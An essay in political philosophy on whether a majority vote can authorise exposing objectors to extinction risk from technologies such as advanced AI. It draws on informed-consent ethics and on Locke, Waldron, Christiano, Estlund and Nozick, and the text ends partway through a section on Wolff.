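# Can a Democratic Decision Replace Individual Consent to Existential Risk?

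## From individual consent to a collective decision

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparable and permanent loss of humanity's future. Advanced artificial intelligence is the leading example today of a technology that may carry such a risk, and people have raised similar worries about nuclear technology, particle physics and solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Whoever builds such a technology exposes everyone else to the risk, including people who would refuse if asked. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whose consent such a project needs, and about whether a democratic decision could replace each person's consent.

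The problem is older than AI. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) recounts that three of them studied the question, found ignition very unlikely and still called for further work. The test went ahead in secret, so the public had no say. A contributor to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick similarly complains that companies deployed AI systems across billions of lives without a referendum.

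### What a patient's refusal does

The complaint draws on the medical idea of informed consent, which is a person's free and informed agreement to what others do to them and includes the power to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this idea came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older trust in the doctor's judgement. On the usual account, a competent adult consents validly when she has received the relevant information, understands it and agrees without coercion.

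Valid consent waives a right. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal Ergo, gives the example of Ezra, who has a right that Daria not kiss him and waives it by saying "Yes." Only Ezra can waive that right. Likewise, in medicine, a patient can refuse treatment no matter how many experts recommend it. Doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, even to save that patient's life.

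Benefit to other people does not normally override the refusal either. Researchers may not conscript subjects for a risky study, even if no one volunteers and a drug that would help many people goes undeveloped as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for an exception when a refusal puts third parties in severe jeopardy. Supporters of a dangerous technology often point to the lives it would save, so it matters whether refusing its risks falls under this exception. If a cure never arrives because people refused the risk, their refusal seems more like declining to join the drug study than like spreading an infection.

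Some of the usual reasons for honouring a refusal, even a foolish one, apply better than others to a collective decision. Protection is one such reason, since patients tend to know and guard their own good better than doctors do, and a majority might guard most people's interests tolerably well. Another is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, and a vote at least takes the decision away from a few executives. But the appeals to autonomy and personal integrity rest on each person's authority over her own life and body, which other people do not exercise for her by voting. A refusal is also harder to invalidate than an agreement. Doctors may not strap a patient to the bed for a safe and useful operation that he refused because of a simple misunderstanding, though the same misunderstanding could have invalidated his consent. In a ballot, votes for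 and against count equally even if they rest on a misunderstanding.

### Why the veto does not carry over to groups

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, credits Martin and Schinzinger's work of the early 1980s with proposing informed consent for engineering, where experts had mostly decided by themselves which risks were acceptable. In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent does not carry over to decisions that concern a group. A surgeon knows which patient is affected, but nobody can list exactly the people whom a factory or a new road will affect. Consent also gives each individual a veto, which Hansson thought unrealistic for everyone affected by an engineering project. His main objection was that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal to accept or reject, when they ought to help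 work out the alternatives.

These objections carry different weight when the risk is extinction. The people exposed are easy to list, since they include everyone alive (people not yet born are another matter). The veto becomes extremely obstructive, because even if only one person in a billion refused, eight people could each stop the project. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies to a yes-or-no referendum as much as to a consent form.

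Other writers on risk have reached the same conclusion about vetoes by considering ordinary activities. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* warns of "a society of stalemates", in which a few objectors block industries that everyone needs. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder observes that an unqualified right against imposed risk would drastically restrict freedom, because almost anything people do in a technological society puts others at some risk. But Steigleder adds that an ethics of rights cannot treat such risks as unobjectionable.

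Arguments of this kind work best against a veto over small and common risks. A veto that applied only to serious risks of extinction would still allow the factories and roads. But it is hard to say how high a risk must be before the veto applies. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and that a probability of one in 10³⁰ is not worth objecting to. According to *Risk Ethics*, no one has found a credible way to derive the probability below which a right no longer applies. Even if the threshold is vague, a 10% chance of extinction would seem to lie well above any plausible one. The remaining objection to the veto is that a single holdout could deprive everyone else of a very large benefit.

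Asveld deliberately leaves the number of people out of the comparison and has other grounds for giving the individual less power over technology than over treatment. Patients mostly share medicine's aim, while citizens disagree about what a technology is for. Patients who enter the clinic have also already accepted the premises on which medicine works. More important here, a doctor can usually state the risk and let the patient judge whether it is worth taking. With a new technology, the risk estimate itself depends on contested assumptions, so laypeople would be deciding questions of fact as well as value. Asveld therefore wants a more extensive debate about technology, in which lay judgement is advisory, not binding.

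### Consent without asking everyone

Even if nobody can get separate consent from each of eight billion people, consent might still take some other form. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines three models of consent that writers on risk have used. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is a good test of these models because some versions of it, such as injecting sulphate particles into the atmosphere, would affect people everywhere, with no way to opt out.

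Explicit consent is the kind used in medicine, where each person directly agrees to the decision. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of rules for geoengineering, researchers should ideally obtain it from the people their work affects. Wong thinks this is practically impossible on a planetary scale. People who do not yet exist cannot agree, scientists cannot explain what they do not know themselves, and it is hard to call agreement voluntary when refusing changes nothing.

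Implied consent is agreement that an observer infers from what people have accepted elsewhere. On this reasoning, people who live with one technology have in effect accepted another of similar risk. Some writers also infer consent from what people pay to avoid risks in the market, or accept as payment for taking them. Wong objects that this needs an objective scale of risk, and values that stay the same between market and politics and over time. Whoever controlled the scale could then decide for everyone else. The inference seems even weaker for extinction, because the risks a motorist takes with a few lives don't show how she would value the lives of everyone.

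Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational and choosing through a fair procedure. It doesn't require anyone to actually consent, and critics from Ronald Dworkin onwards have asked how an agreement that nobody made can legitimize anything. One answer is that the fairness of the imagined conditions makes the agreement legitimate, but Wong notes that one could then appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. People with incompatible ideas of a good life also may not accept the same conditions.

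Wong does not choose between explicit and hypothetical consent. He argues that people who think of democracy as direct participation naturally prefer explicit consent, while a supporter of representative government might accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. The model of consent therefore depends on the theory of democracy. Wong also notes that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer called for informed consent to geoengineering research in 2009. By 2013 they wanted legitimate political institutions to decide instead, provided that these institutions represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. The requirement to respect moral rights may bring back the claim of a person who refuses, even though individual consent is no longer required.

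The philosopher Jukka Varelius has tried to preserve informed consent for group decisions, where Hansson would give it up. He examined the prospects of "collective informed consent" in 2008, and in an article the next year he answered the objection that requiring consent always gives each person a veto. He argued that a veto is sometimes right, and that otherwise each person's share in the decision should be proportional to her interest in the outcome. An owner, for example, has no veto over the use of land that means nothing to her when other people need it to survive. Proportional shares make sense for a factory, whose neighbours stand to lose more than its distant customers. They help less with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. Either that interest is grave enough for a veto, and one person can stop the project, or everyone has a roughly equal share and the decision becomes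 a vote.

Collective consent has recent defenders in other fields too. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) recommend exploring it for personal data, partly because different users' data are interlinked and partly because the harms often fall on communities. Such interdependence explains why one person's consent may not be enough, but not yet why other people's consent should override her refusal.

### Häggström's substitute

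Häggström applied the question to AI in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family can decline, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives such a release might put at risk.

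Häggström argues that AI companies should have "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large", rather than informed consent from every individual. He accepts that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit projects affecting many people and halt technological progress. He also quotes Hansson's view that anything less than a veto does not deserve to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He therefore concludes that the medical notion of informed consent is ill suited to decisions of this scale. Collective consent, as he means it, would require elections that put AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understand that risk. He saw neither in 2025. His demand does not rest on the risk of extinction alone, since he expects even a successful outcome to disrupt every part of the labour market and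 transform society.

Hansson's remark about opting out also applies to this proposal. Voters on the losing side cannot opt out of a technology that may kill them, so the majority's agreement is not their consent. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, makes the point about politics in general, arguing that saying "the people" chose a policy obscures the fact that some of them chose a competing one. Häggström gives consent only a short section and does not explain why the majority's agreement should bind the minority. Because his "collective consent" does not let individuals refuse, a better name is democratic authorization, meaning permission for a risky act that a majority or its elected representatives give, and that supporters claim also covers those who object. Such authorization may still justify imposing the risk, but the justification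 would have to come from democracy rather than consent.

### The referendum case

Suppose 8 billion people vote on a project with a 90% chance of great benefit and a 10% chance of human extinction. The result is 60% yes and 40% no.

The no side contains 0.4 × 8 billion = 3.2 billion refusers, who would be exposed to a risk they do not agree to bear. If the project goes ahead, each of them has a 10% chance of dying from it, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 3.2 billion = 320 million among refusers and 480 million among yes voters. These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, in which the project kills either everyone or no one. A larger majority would reduce the number of refusers but not the risk to each of them. At 99% in favour, 80 million refusers would still face a 10% chance of death.

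Smaller probabilities reduce the expected deaths, but even a very small one leaves thousands. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and in this example 3,200 of those would be among the refusers. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That concern has little force when the probability is 10%.

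The case assumes conditions that favour democracy. Everyone at risk has a vote, everyone knows the odds, and the ballot concerns only this project. Real decisions about AI have none of these features, and Häggström stresses that nobody has reliable probabilities for them. But if a vote cannot bind refusers under these conditions, it can hardly bind them under worse ones. Stipulating the odds also removes Asveld's main reason for treating lay judgement as advisory. Once everyone agrees on the 10%, they only have to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and Asveld regards the individual as a legitimate authority on that moral question.

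The 4.8 billion yes voters are less of a problem, because a free and informed yes may waive the voter's own right, much as a patient's signature does. The project might even be in every refuser's interest. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a collectivist principle, on which benefits to anyone can outweigh a risk, with an individualist one, on which the benefits must go to the person who bears the risk. If the promised benefit is large enough and reaches everybody, the project could satisfy both principles. The refusers would then be like the Jehovah's Witness, whose doctors may not proceed even if they are right about the medicine.

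### Three questions inside "authorize"

To say that the referendum authorizes the project may mean that the voters had the right to decide, that the refusers must go along with the result, or that running the risk is morally acceptable. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a city council may have the right to decide whether to open a bridge, and residents who opposed the opening may have a duty not to blockade it, even though opening the bridge is wrong because the engineers have found a crack.

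Legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral right to make and enforce a decision, even a mistaken one. Authority is the power to place others under a duty to comply. In most of politics, complying means doing something, such as paying a tax, but refusers face the risk of extinction whatever they do. Authority in the referendum case therefore concerns whether they may withhold their labour, block the site or sabotage the equipment. Permissibility is whether the act is morally allowed, which is a separate question from who had the right to decide on it. Wong makes a similar distinction when he says that even a generally legitimate geoengineering programme must still be morally justified to the individuals it puts at risk. He also accepts that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery, so even a unanimous yes vote might not settle whether the act is permissible.

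Theorists answer these questions in four ways. Democratic proceduralists hold that a fair vote among equals gives the majority the right to decide and obliges those who refuse consent to accept the result. Rights theorists reply that only the individual can waive her right to life, so a majority cannot do it for her. Contractualists ask whether anyone exposed to the risk could reasonably reject the principle that permits it, which a vote does not settle. Consequentialists compare the expected good and harm of going ahead, and value a vote only for its effect on the outcome.

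## The case that a fair vote binds those who refuse

Democratic proceduralists give several reasons why people who lose a majority vote have a duty to accept the result. The oldest, John Locke's, still relies on consent. Each member consents once to belong to the community, and that consent then covers decisions she dislikes.

### Locke's single body

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government*, grants the refuser that people are by nature free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. A community therefore forms only when each member agrees to join. The members then make up one body, which can move in only one direction and has to go where the greater force carries it. Locke takes that force to be the will of the majority. A member who had to obey only the decisions she agreed with would be as free as before she joined, and her agreement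 to join would mean nothing. Locke adds that unanimity is next to impossible, because illness and business keep some members away and the rest have different opinions and interests, so a society that required it would dissolve almost at once.

Suppose all 8 billion voters in the referendum case had joined one such community. Each refuser would then have agreed in advance to abide by majority decisions, and voting no this time would not release her from that agreement.

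But nobody has founded such a community. Locke thought that separate commonwealths remain in a state of nature towards one another. He held that a person tacitly consents to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads, but this binds her only to that government's laws and only while she stays. Someone who refuses a risk of extinction cannot escape it by leaving. Locke also thought that people could set up a community without wronging those who stayed out, because the outsiders kept the liberty they already had, but a project that risked extinction would not leave outsiders as they were if it failed.

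Even within a single community, the argument shows only that members cannot require unanimity for everything. They could still require unanimity, or near-unanimity, for serious risks of extinction. Locke allows founders to agree to require more than a bare majority.

### When people disagree about the right itself

A refuser might accept majority rule for taxes and roads and still say that her right to life is not up for a vote. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers an answer in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), where he argues that a democratic society should let its legislature, rather than its courts, make the final decision on disputes about rights. He imagines a society whose members mostly take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what they require, as people do over abortion or hate speech. These disputes often concern central cases of a right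 as well as marginal ones. Waldron allows that there may be a truth about rights, but he thinks reasonable people can still disagree about what it is. They have to act together on some of these matters, so they need a way to choose among the competing views. They can't choose by appealing to rights, because they disagree about what rights require.

In an earlier book, *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron defends majority voting on the ground that giving each vote equal weight is "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*). Handing the question to judges would not avoid voting, since judges also disagree about rights and usually settle their disagreements by majority.

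In the referendum case, a refuser says the project violates her right to life. A yes voter also believes in the right to life, but thinks it is compatible with a 10% risk that everyone shares in return for a very large benefit. Neither can prove the other wrong. If the refuser's objection stops the project, her view of the right prevails over the views of 4.8 billion people who have thought about it as carefully as she has. In a vote, her view at least counts as much as anyone else's.

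Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find similar reasoning in proposals to let the public decide which values AI systems should follow. If people knew which norms were correct, they could justify imposing them by proving it. Without that knowledge they face a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democracy hope to fill with a political justification. The referendum case suits this approach because it leaves only the moral question open. But Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democracy can fill the gap alone, and suggest combining public input with expert judgement.

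Waldron's argument assumes universal suffrage, an elected legislature that debates and scrutinizes bills at several stages, independent courts, and a general commitment to rights, and he accepts that it may fail if any of these is missing. A single worldwide ballot would have few of the legislative safeguards, and many of its voters would live under governments that do not respect rights. Waldron also says that settling an issue gives people a basis for acting together but never disposes of the issue. People who lose a vote on abortion can campaign to reverse it. After a failed project, nobody would be left to campaign, which removes part of what normally makes losing a vote tolerable.

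### Deaths from going ahead and deaths from stopping

The refuser can answer both Locke and Waldron by proposing that everyone wait until they agree, since waiting seems to wrong nobody. But if the project would have cured common diseases and refusers block it, people will go on dying of those diseases, and they did not consent to that either. This symmetry argument is perhaps the best reply to anyone who treats stopping as the neutral choice.

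About 60 million people die each year. If success would prevent half of those deaths, a 90% chance of success would save an average of 0.9 × 30 million = 27 million lives a year. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. After about 30 years, blocking the project would therefore have led to as many expected deaths as going ahead. If success prevented only a tenth of deaths, this would take about 150 years. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for blocking.

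One difference is that the project would kill the refusers, while disease would kill the patients. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save, which is one reason researchers may not conscript subjects for a drug trial. But someone who holds back a lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying that the sea drowned the swimmer, and a refuser with a veto similarly goes beyond declining to help, because she stops willing developers from helping willing patients.

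The man would have a better excuse if the lifeguard had to drive at speed through the crowd he was sitting in to reach the water. Whether he may stop her would then depend on whether she may endanger him to save the swimmer. In the same way, whether refusers wrong the patients by blocking the project depends on whether the developers had a right to endanger the refusers. The symmetry argument was meant to help settle whether they had that right, but it cannot, because it already depends on the answer.

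Refusers can also lift a veto later, and developers may find a safer way to the same cures. Stopping may therefore delay the benefit rather than lose it permanently, although it would still come too late for people who die in the meantime. A yes-or-no ballot does not distinguish between delay and permanent loss.

Neither option has everyone's consent, so a lack of unanimous consent cannot by itself rule out going ahead. If neither option has a prior claim, a procedure that favours neither in advance, such as simple majority rule, seems fair. If stopping has a prior claim because it kills nobody, the yes side may need much more than 60% of the vote.

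### Christiano on treating others as equals

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a different reason to obey. In his 2008 book *The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that a citizen who overrides a democratic decision puts her own judgement above that of her equals, and so treats them as inferiors.

Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but that they disagree about how to do so. Each member has an interest in correcting for other people's biases, feeling at home in the society and being affirmed by others as an equal. Christiano concludes that society should treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, which he calls public equality. An equal vote achieves this even for the losers, because they can see that their judgement counted for as much as anyone's.

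Each refuser had one vote, like everyone else. If she sabotages the equipment, she acts on her own view of how much risk humanity should run and gives no weight to the view of 4.8 billion others. On Christiano's account, she owes it to them to comply.

A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) rejects the idea that nobody can justifiably rank one person's judgement above another's. Its author believes, with good reason, that his brother-in-law, a surgeon, has better medical judgement than he does, and that airline pilots know better than he does about flying. This reply works best when voters disagree about facts. An engineer who has calculated that a reactor will explode can trust her own figures over her neighbours' opinions without thinking them inferior. But in the referendum case everyone knows the odds, and it is hard to see who would be an expert on whether the benefit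 is worth the risk.

The refuser may also reply that she is claiming only a right to decide about her own life, not superior judgement. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood need not think he knows more medicine than his doctors. But his refusal settles only his own treatment, whereas hers, if it stops the project, settles the matter for everyone.

Christiano places limits on democratic authority. Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that Christiano grounds liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and association, in the same idea of public equality as democracy itself. A majority that knowingly violates the core of those rights therefore destroys the basis of its own authority, and Christiano thinks its decision has none, even if the violation is small. For example, a legislature's decision to bar one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would have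 no authority, even though it was made democratically.

It is less clear that a 10% risk of extinction exceeds Christiano's limits on democratic authority. The rights he lists are conscience, association, expression and privacy, along with democratic rights and an economic minimum. He also says that major injustices leave democratic authority intact unless they amount to public inequality. The project endangers yes voters and refusers alike, so it does not obviously mark anyone as inferior. On this reading, even a seriously unjust vote could bind the people whose lives it puts at risk. But one could argue that the project threatens the core of every liberal right, since nobody can exercise any of them after extinction. The first reading fits Christiano's wording better, though many people would see its implication as a reason to add another limit.

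Christiano's limit on permanent minorities matters more if such votes recur. A permanent minority is a sizeable group that never, or almost never, gets its way, and its existence undercuts the majority's authority. One lost referendum does not create such a group, but suppose the same cautious 40% lose seven similar votes in a row. If each project carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Christiano's usual remedies are partial autonomy for the minority or strong rights of consultation, but autonomy would not protect a region from extinction.

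Christiano also thinks equal votes are especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes. Extinction would kill everyone, but people's stakes in the whole gamble are unequal. A dying patient has little time to lose and perhaps decades to gain, while a healthy child has nearly the reverse.

If a majority might violate a minority's rights, Christiano doubts that giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably solve the problem. His point applies most strongly to a small group that governs. People with a veto have less power because they can only block a risk, though in the referendum case they could still deprive billions of a cure.

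Even where arguments like Christiano's succeed, they may not cover every law. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for cases in which a state makes and enforces laws that its subjects have no moral duty to obey. Making laws democratically may reduce the number of these gaps without eliminating them.

### Estlund on refusals that do not count

David Estlund agrees that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he bases authority on what people ought to consent to. Everyone accepts that consent is sometimes void, as when a robber extracts a signature at gunpoint. Estlund proposes that a refusal can be void too. If it was wrong of someone to refuse an authority, he comes under that authority as though he had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent.

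In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant needs uninjured passengers to help the injured. She tells one of them to do as she says, but he refuses to take orders from her. Because he ought to have agreed, he still has a duty to follow her instructions.

To extend this to democracy, Estlund has to show that refusing a democratic procedure's authority is also wrong. He argues that people need some procedure for making important common decisions, and that they should accept the one likely to produce the best decisions among those acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He thinks democracy qualifies, provided it does better than a random choice.

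In the referendum case, the argument would be that humanity needs a decision about the project, and that a fair and informed vote is the best acceptable way to make it. It would follow that each refuser ought to have accepted the vote's authority, so her refusal is void and she has a duty to comply.

The claim that the refuser ought to have accepted the risk is the doubtful step. The passenger faces an hour or two of bandaging wounds, while the refuser faces a 10% chance of death. People do not usually think anyone must accept so high a risk for others' benefit, and they admire volunteers who do because they could have declined. If the risk were one in a billion and the benefit unchanged, refusing would be much harder to defend.

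Obeying someone is also different from letting her do something to one's body. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the procedure. So even a wrongful refusal can bind others when a person's body is at stake. Normative consent might oblige refusers not to sabotage the project without permitting the majority to endanger them.

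### Conscription and compulsory vaccination

Proceduralists can also point out that democracies already impose some risk of death on people who object to it, through compulsory vaccination and conscription. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. He compared this power to conscription, under which a state may force a man into the army and risk his being shot.

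Vaccination is a poor analogy for the referendum. American surveys in the 1960s found about one death per million first smallpox vaccinations, and a 10% risk is 100,000 times as high. Jacobson could also pay the fine and stay unvaccinated, and the Court suggested that the law should not apply to an adult whom vaccination would probably kill. The project has no such exemption. Someone who refuses the project's risk also spreads no infection, as an unvaccinated person could during an outbreak.

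The risks of conscription are closer in size. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, and roughly 400,000 of them (2.5%) died. Soviet forces lost a far larger share, so some conscripts have faced more than a 10% chance of dying. But drafts usually spare children and the old, and many countries let conscientious objectors do other work.

Locke uses the example of a soldier to explain what such a power is for. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he is almost sure to die, but may not take a penny of the soldier's money. The sergeant has his power for "the preservation of the rest", and taking the money would not serve that purpose. When a soldier dies, the community that sent him normally survives, and it can support his family and vote out the government that wasted his life. If the project fails, the community that the power was meant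 to preserve dies too.

The comparison with conscription would be much closer if the project were a defence. Suppose an asteroid had a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and the only way to deflect it carried a 10% chance of doing the same. Those who approved the attempt would be trying to save everyone, including those who refused. The project in the referendum offers a great benefit instead of rescue from a greater danger, and conscription for a war fought to enrich the country would be hard to defend even if a majority wanted it. Some refusers will also reject conscription, so the fact that states practise it does not settle the matter for them.

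### What public participation can add

Ferretti (2006), in *Participation, Democratic Deficit and Good Regulation*, separates two arguments for giving the public a say in risk decisions. The first is about self-government: regulators impose risks on people who have not consented, and participation makes this legitimate by giving those people some control. The second is about knowledge: laypeople bring experience and values that experts miss, so including them leads to better rules. Proceduralists need the first argument, because if a vote were only a source of knowledge, a refuser could learn from the result and still ask why she had to obey it.

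In *Does Controversial Science Call For Public Participation?*, Christiansen, Jonch-Clausen and Kappel (2017) doubt that leading theories of legitimacy support special public participation in decisions about controversial science. Using genetically modified (GM) crops as their example, they examine the view that ordinary elections are not enough for these decisions and that governments should add forums such as consensus conferences, in which a panel of laypeople questions experts for a few days and then reports to parliament.

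None of the theories they consider clearly requires this. One theory holds that a policy is legitimate when rational and fully informed people would accept it, so objections based on mistakes don't count. John Rawls allows only reasons that all reasonable citizens can share, which probably excludes the complaint that GM crops are unnatural. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier let citizens reject a coercive law for reasons of their own, but merely permitting GM crops may not coerce anyone. A proceduralist can accept deciding on GM crops through the same elections and legislation that already settle taxes and schools.

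For AI, this suggests that a special referendum may be unnecessary where ordinary democracy works well, but it does not show that majorities lack the power to bind refusers. GM crops are also an easier case, because scientists have found no solid evidence that they are dangerous, whereas the refusers in the referendum case have their facts right. It is harder to say that permitting the project leaves these refusers alone, since it may kill them.

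A separate difficulty is that voters can get the facts wrong. In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's principle that governments should respond to people's values, not their blunders. People tend to overestimate vivid dangers such as tornadoes and underestimate familiar ones such as diabetes. Their political outlook also affects which risks they believe in. In one American survey, 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans said that humans were warming the planet.

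Christiansen and Hallsson think the ideal is to follow the preferences people would have if they believed the facts, but those preferences are hard to find out. A government can follow people's actual opinions, which gives weight to their errors, or ignore those opinions, which neglects their values. The referendum case avoids this dilemma only because everyone knows the odds. Christiansen and Hallsson also argue that when the evidence leaves a range of possible answers, scientific experts have no special claim to choose among them, and public attitudes may help to decide. This supports giving voters a role in decisions about AI, where expert estimates of the risk differ widely.

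### The refuser who is also a democrat

Many refusers will believe in democracy, so a vote to go ahead with the project leaves them with conflicting beliefs. In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim imagined a machine that takes in everyone's votes and picks the winning policy. A voter thinks policy A ought to happen and votes for it, but the machine picks B. As a democrat she now thinks B ought to happen, yet she still thinks A ought to happen, and the two exclude each other. For a refuser, A is stopping the project and B is going ahead.

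She could escape by saying that she wanted A only if most people wanted it. Wollheim rejects this because the machine needs voters with views of their own. If everyone merely wanted whatever won, there would be nothing to count. She could also say that she accepts B only out of prudence. That may be true of some people, but it does not help a democrat who thinks she has a moral duty to accept the result.

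In his own solution, Wollheim distinguishes two kinds of principle. People apply a direct principle when they judge an act by what it is, as in condemning murder or lying. They apply an oblique principle when they judge it by how it was chosen, such as by majority vote. The refuser can, without contradicting herself, believe on direct grounds that the project should stop and on oblique grounds that it should go ahead.

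This works only if the principles are compatible. A refuser who merely thinks the gamble is bad can accept defeat, as she would accept a budget she had voted against. But she may instead believe that nobody has the right to expose her to a serious risk of death without her consent. Under that principle, the majority has no right to decide, so she cannot also hold that she must accept whatever it chooses.

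## The case that no majority can waive another person's right to life

A refuser who denies that anyone may expose her to a serious risk of death without her consent can defend her view with an argument about which powers people can pass on to a group. Call it the transfer argument:

1. Only the person who holds a right can waive it.
2. No voter holds another person's right to life.
3. Voters who combine do not gain a power to waive other people's rights that none of them had alone.

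Therefore, no majority can waive a refuser's right to life. In the referendum case, each of the 4.8 billion yes voters may waive her own right, but none of them can waive a refuser's, and combining their votes does not create that power. A larger majority would also be unable to waive the rights of the remaining refusers.

Supporters of democracy dispute the premise about combining, because majorities seem entitled to do many things that individuals are not, such as levy taxes. Locke, Robert Nozick and Robert Paul Wolff all give reasons to think that a majority's power has limits, though some of their reasons support a stronger conclusion than someone refusing the risk needs.

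### Locke on powers that nobody has to give

Locke supports majority rule by treating the community as a single body, but in the same treatise he limits what the majority may do. He describes the legislature's power as the joint power that all the members gave up to it. That power cannot be greater than what they had before, because "no Body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". Nobody has arbitrary power over another person's life, so the legislature has none either. Locke adds that no human law is valid against the preservation of mankind, which he considers the fundamental law of nature.

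He also thinks pooling power is dangerous, because a man exposed to the arbitrary will of one ruler who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a man exposed to the arbitrary wills of 100,000 separate people. The refuser faces the same danger, since the yes voters, who could hardly threaten her life separately, can together build something that might end it.

Locke's limit does not fit the transfer argument exactly, though, because he thought that a person has no arbitrary power over her own life either. Ethics of Suicide's *John Locke*, an entry in an online archive of writings on suicide, traces this view to his belief that people are God's workmanship and God's property. If Locke is right, the yes voters cannot waive even their own rights, and a unanimous vote would not authorize the project. Someone who refuses the risk and thinks that her life is her own can still accept Locke's point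 about transfer without his claim about God.

Locke is also writing about a power to destroy people, whereas the yes voters accept a risk to gain a benefit. His sergeant may send a soldier to almost certain death to preserve the rest. If the project would cure common diseases, its supporters can appeal to preservation too. When Locke discusses taxes, he also treats a man's "own Consent" as the same thing as the consent of the majority, which the refuser denies. But he does this for taxes, which pay for protection that the taxpayer enjoys, and not for lives.

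### Nozick's 10,000 masters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) defends, without relying on God, the premise that people gain no new rights by combining. He imagines people who have no state and hire associations to protect them. An association has only the rights that its clients held as individuals and passed on to it. Nozick acknowledges that a group could permit what none of its members could permit alone if a person's rights took the form "you may do this provided 51 percent of the others agree", but he replies that nobody's rights take that form.

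He gives little argument for the reply, and some rights do seem to depend on what others decide. For example, a homeowner may need the town council's approval to add a storey. But the council's power over the homeowner's freedom to build does not imply that it could vote away a neighbour's right not to have the storey fall on her.

Nozick's best-known illustration is *The Tale of the Slave*, from the same book. He asks the reader to imagine being a slave whose situation improves in stages. At first a brutal master beats the slave at whim. A kinder master beats him only for breaking rules, and a later one lets his slaves work in the city for wages if they send him three-sevenths of their pay. The master then lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how much of everyone's earnings to take and what to forbid. They allow the remaining slave to join the discussion, then promise to open his ballot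 if they split 5,000 to 5,000, and finally count it along with their own. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

*A Heap of Slavery*, a blog post, says Nozick's intended answer is that none of the changes freed the slave. The post also denies that Nozick is merely repeating the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. Some of his changes are large, but at every stage other people control what the slave may do, and at the last stage his vote matters only if the others tie. A refuser's vote mattered as little, because the yes side won by 1.6 billion votes.

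The Tale, however, seems to count against an income tax as much as against a risk of extinction. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) pairs it with another of Nozick's allegories, in which everyone comes to own a share in everyone else, and takes both to show that such government inevitably violates rights. Readers who accept some taxes have a reason to look for the stage at which slavery ended. They could choose the last one, where the former slave has the same vote as everyone else, or point to a change that Nozick leaves out, a limit on what the 10,000 may decide. Foreign residents pay taxes without having a vote, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them slaves, because the government's power over them is limited. A refuser can therefore accept the majority's power over part of her income but reject its power over her life, arguing that the first master's power over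 the slave's life is what made the relationship slavery.

### Wolff on unanimity

Wolff objects to all majority rule. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argues that people have a duty to be autonomous, which means obeying only laws they give themselves. The only form of government he finds that respects this duty is unanimous direct democracy, in which everyone votes on every law and a single no defeats it, so everyone who obeys a law has willed it. Such a system can still bind people to results they dislike. If everyone votes for certain principles of arbitration and the arbitrators later rule against one of them, she must comply because she voted for the principles they applied.

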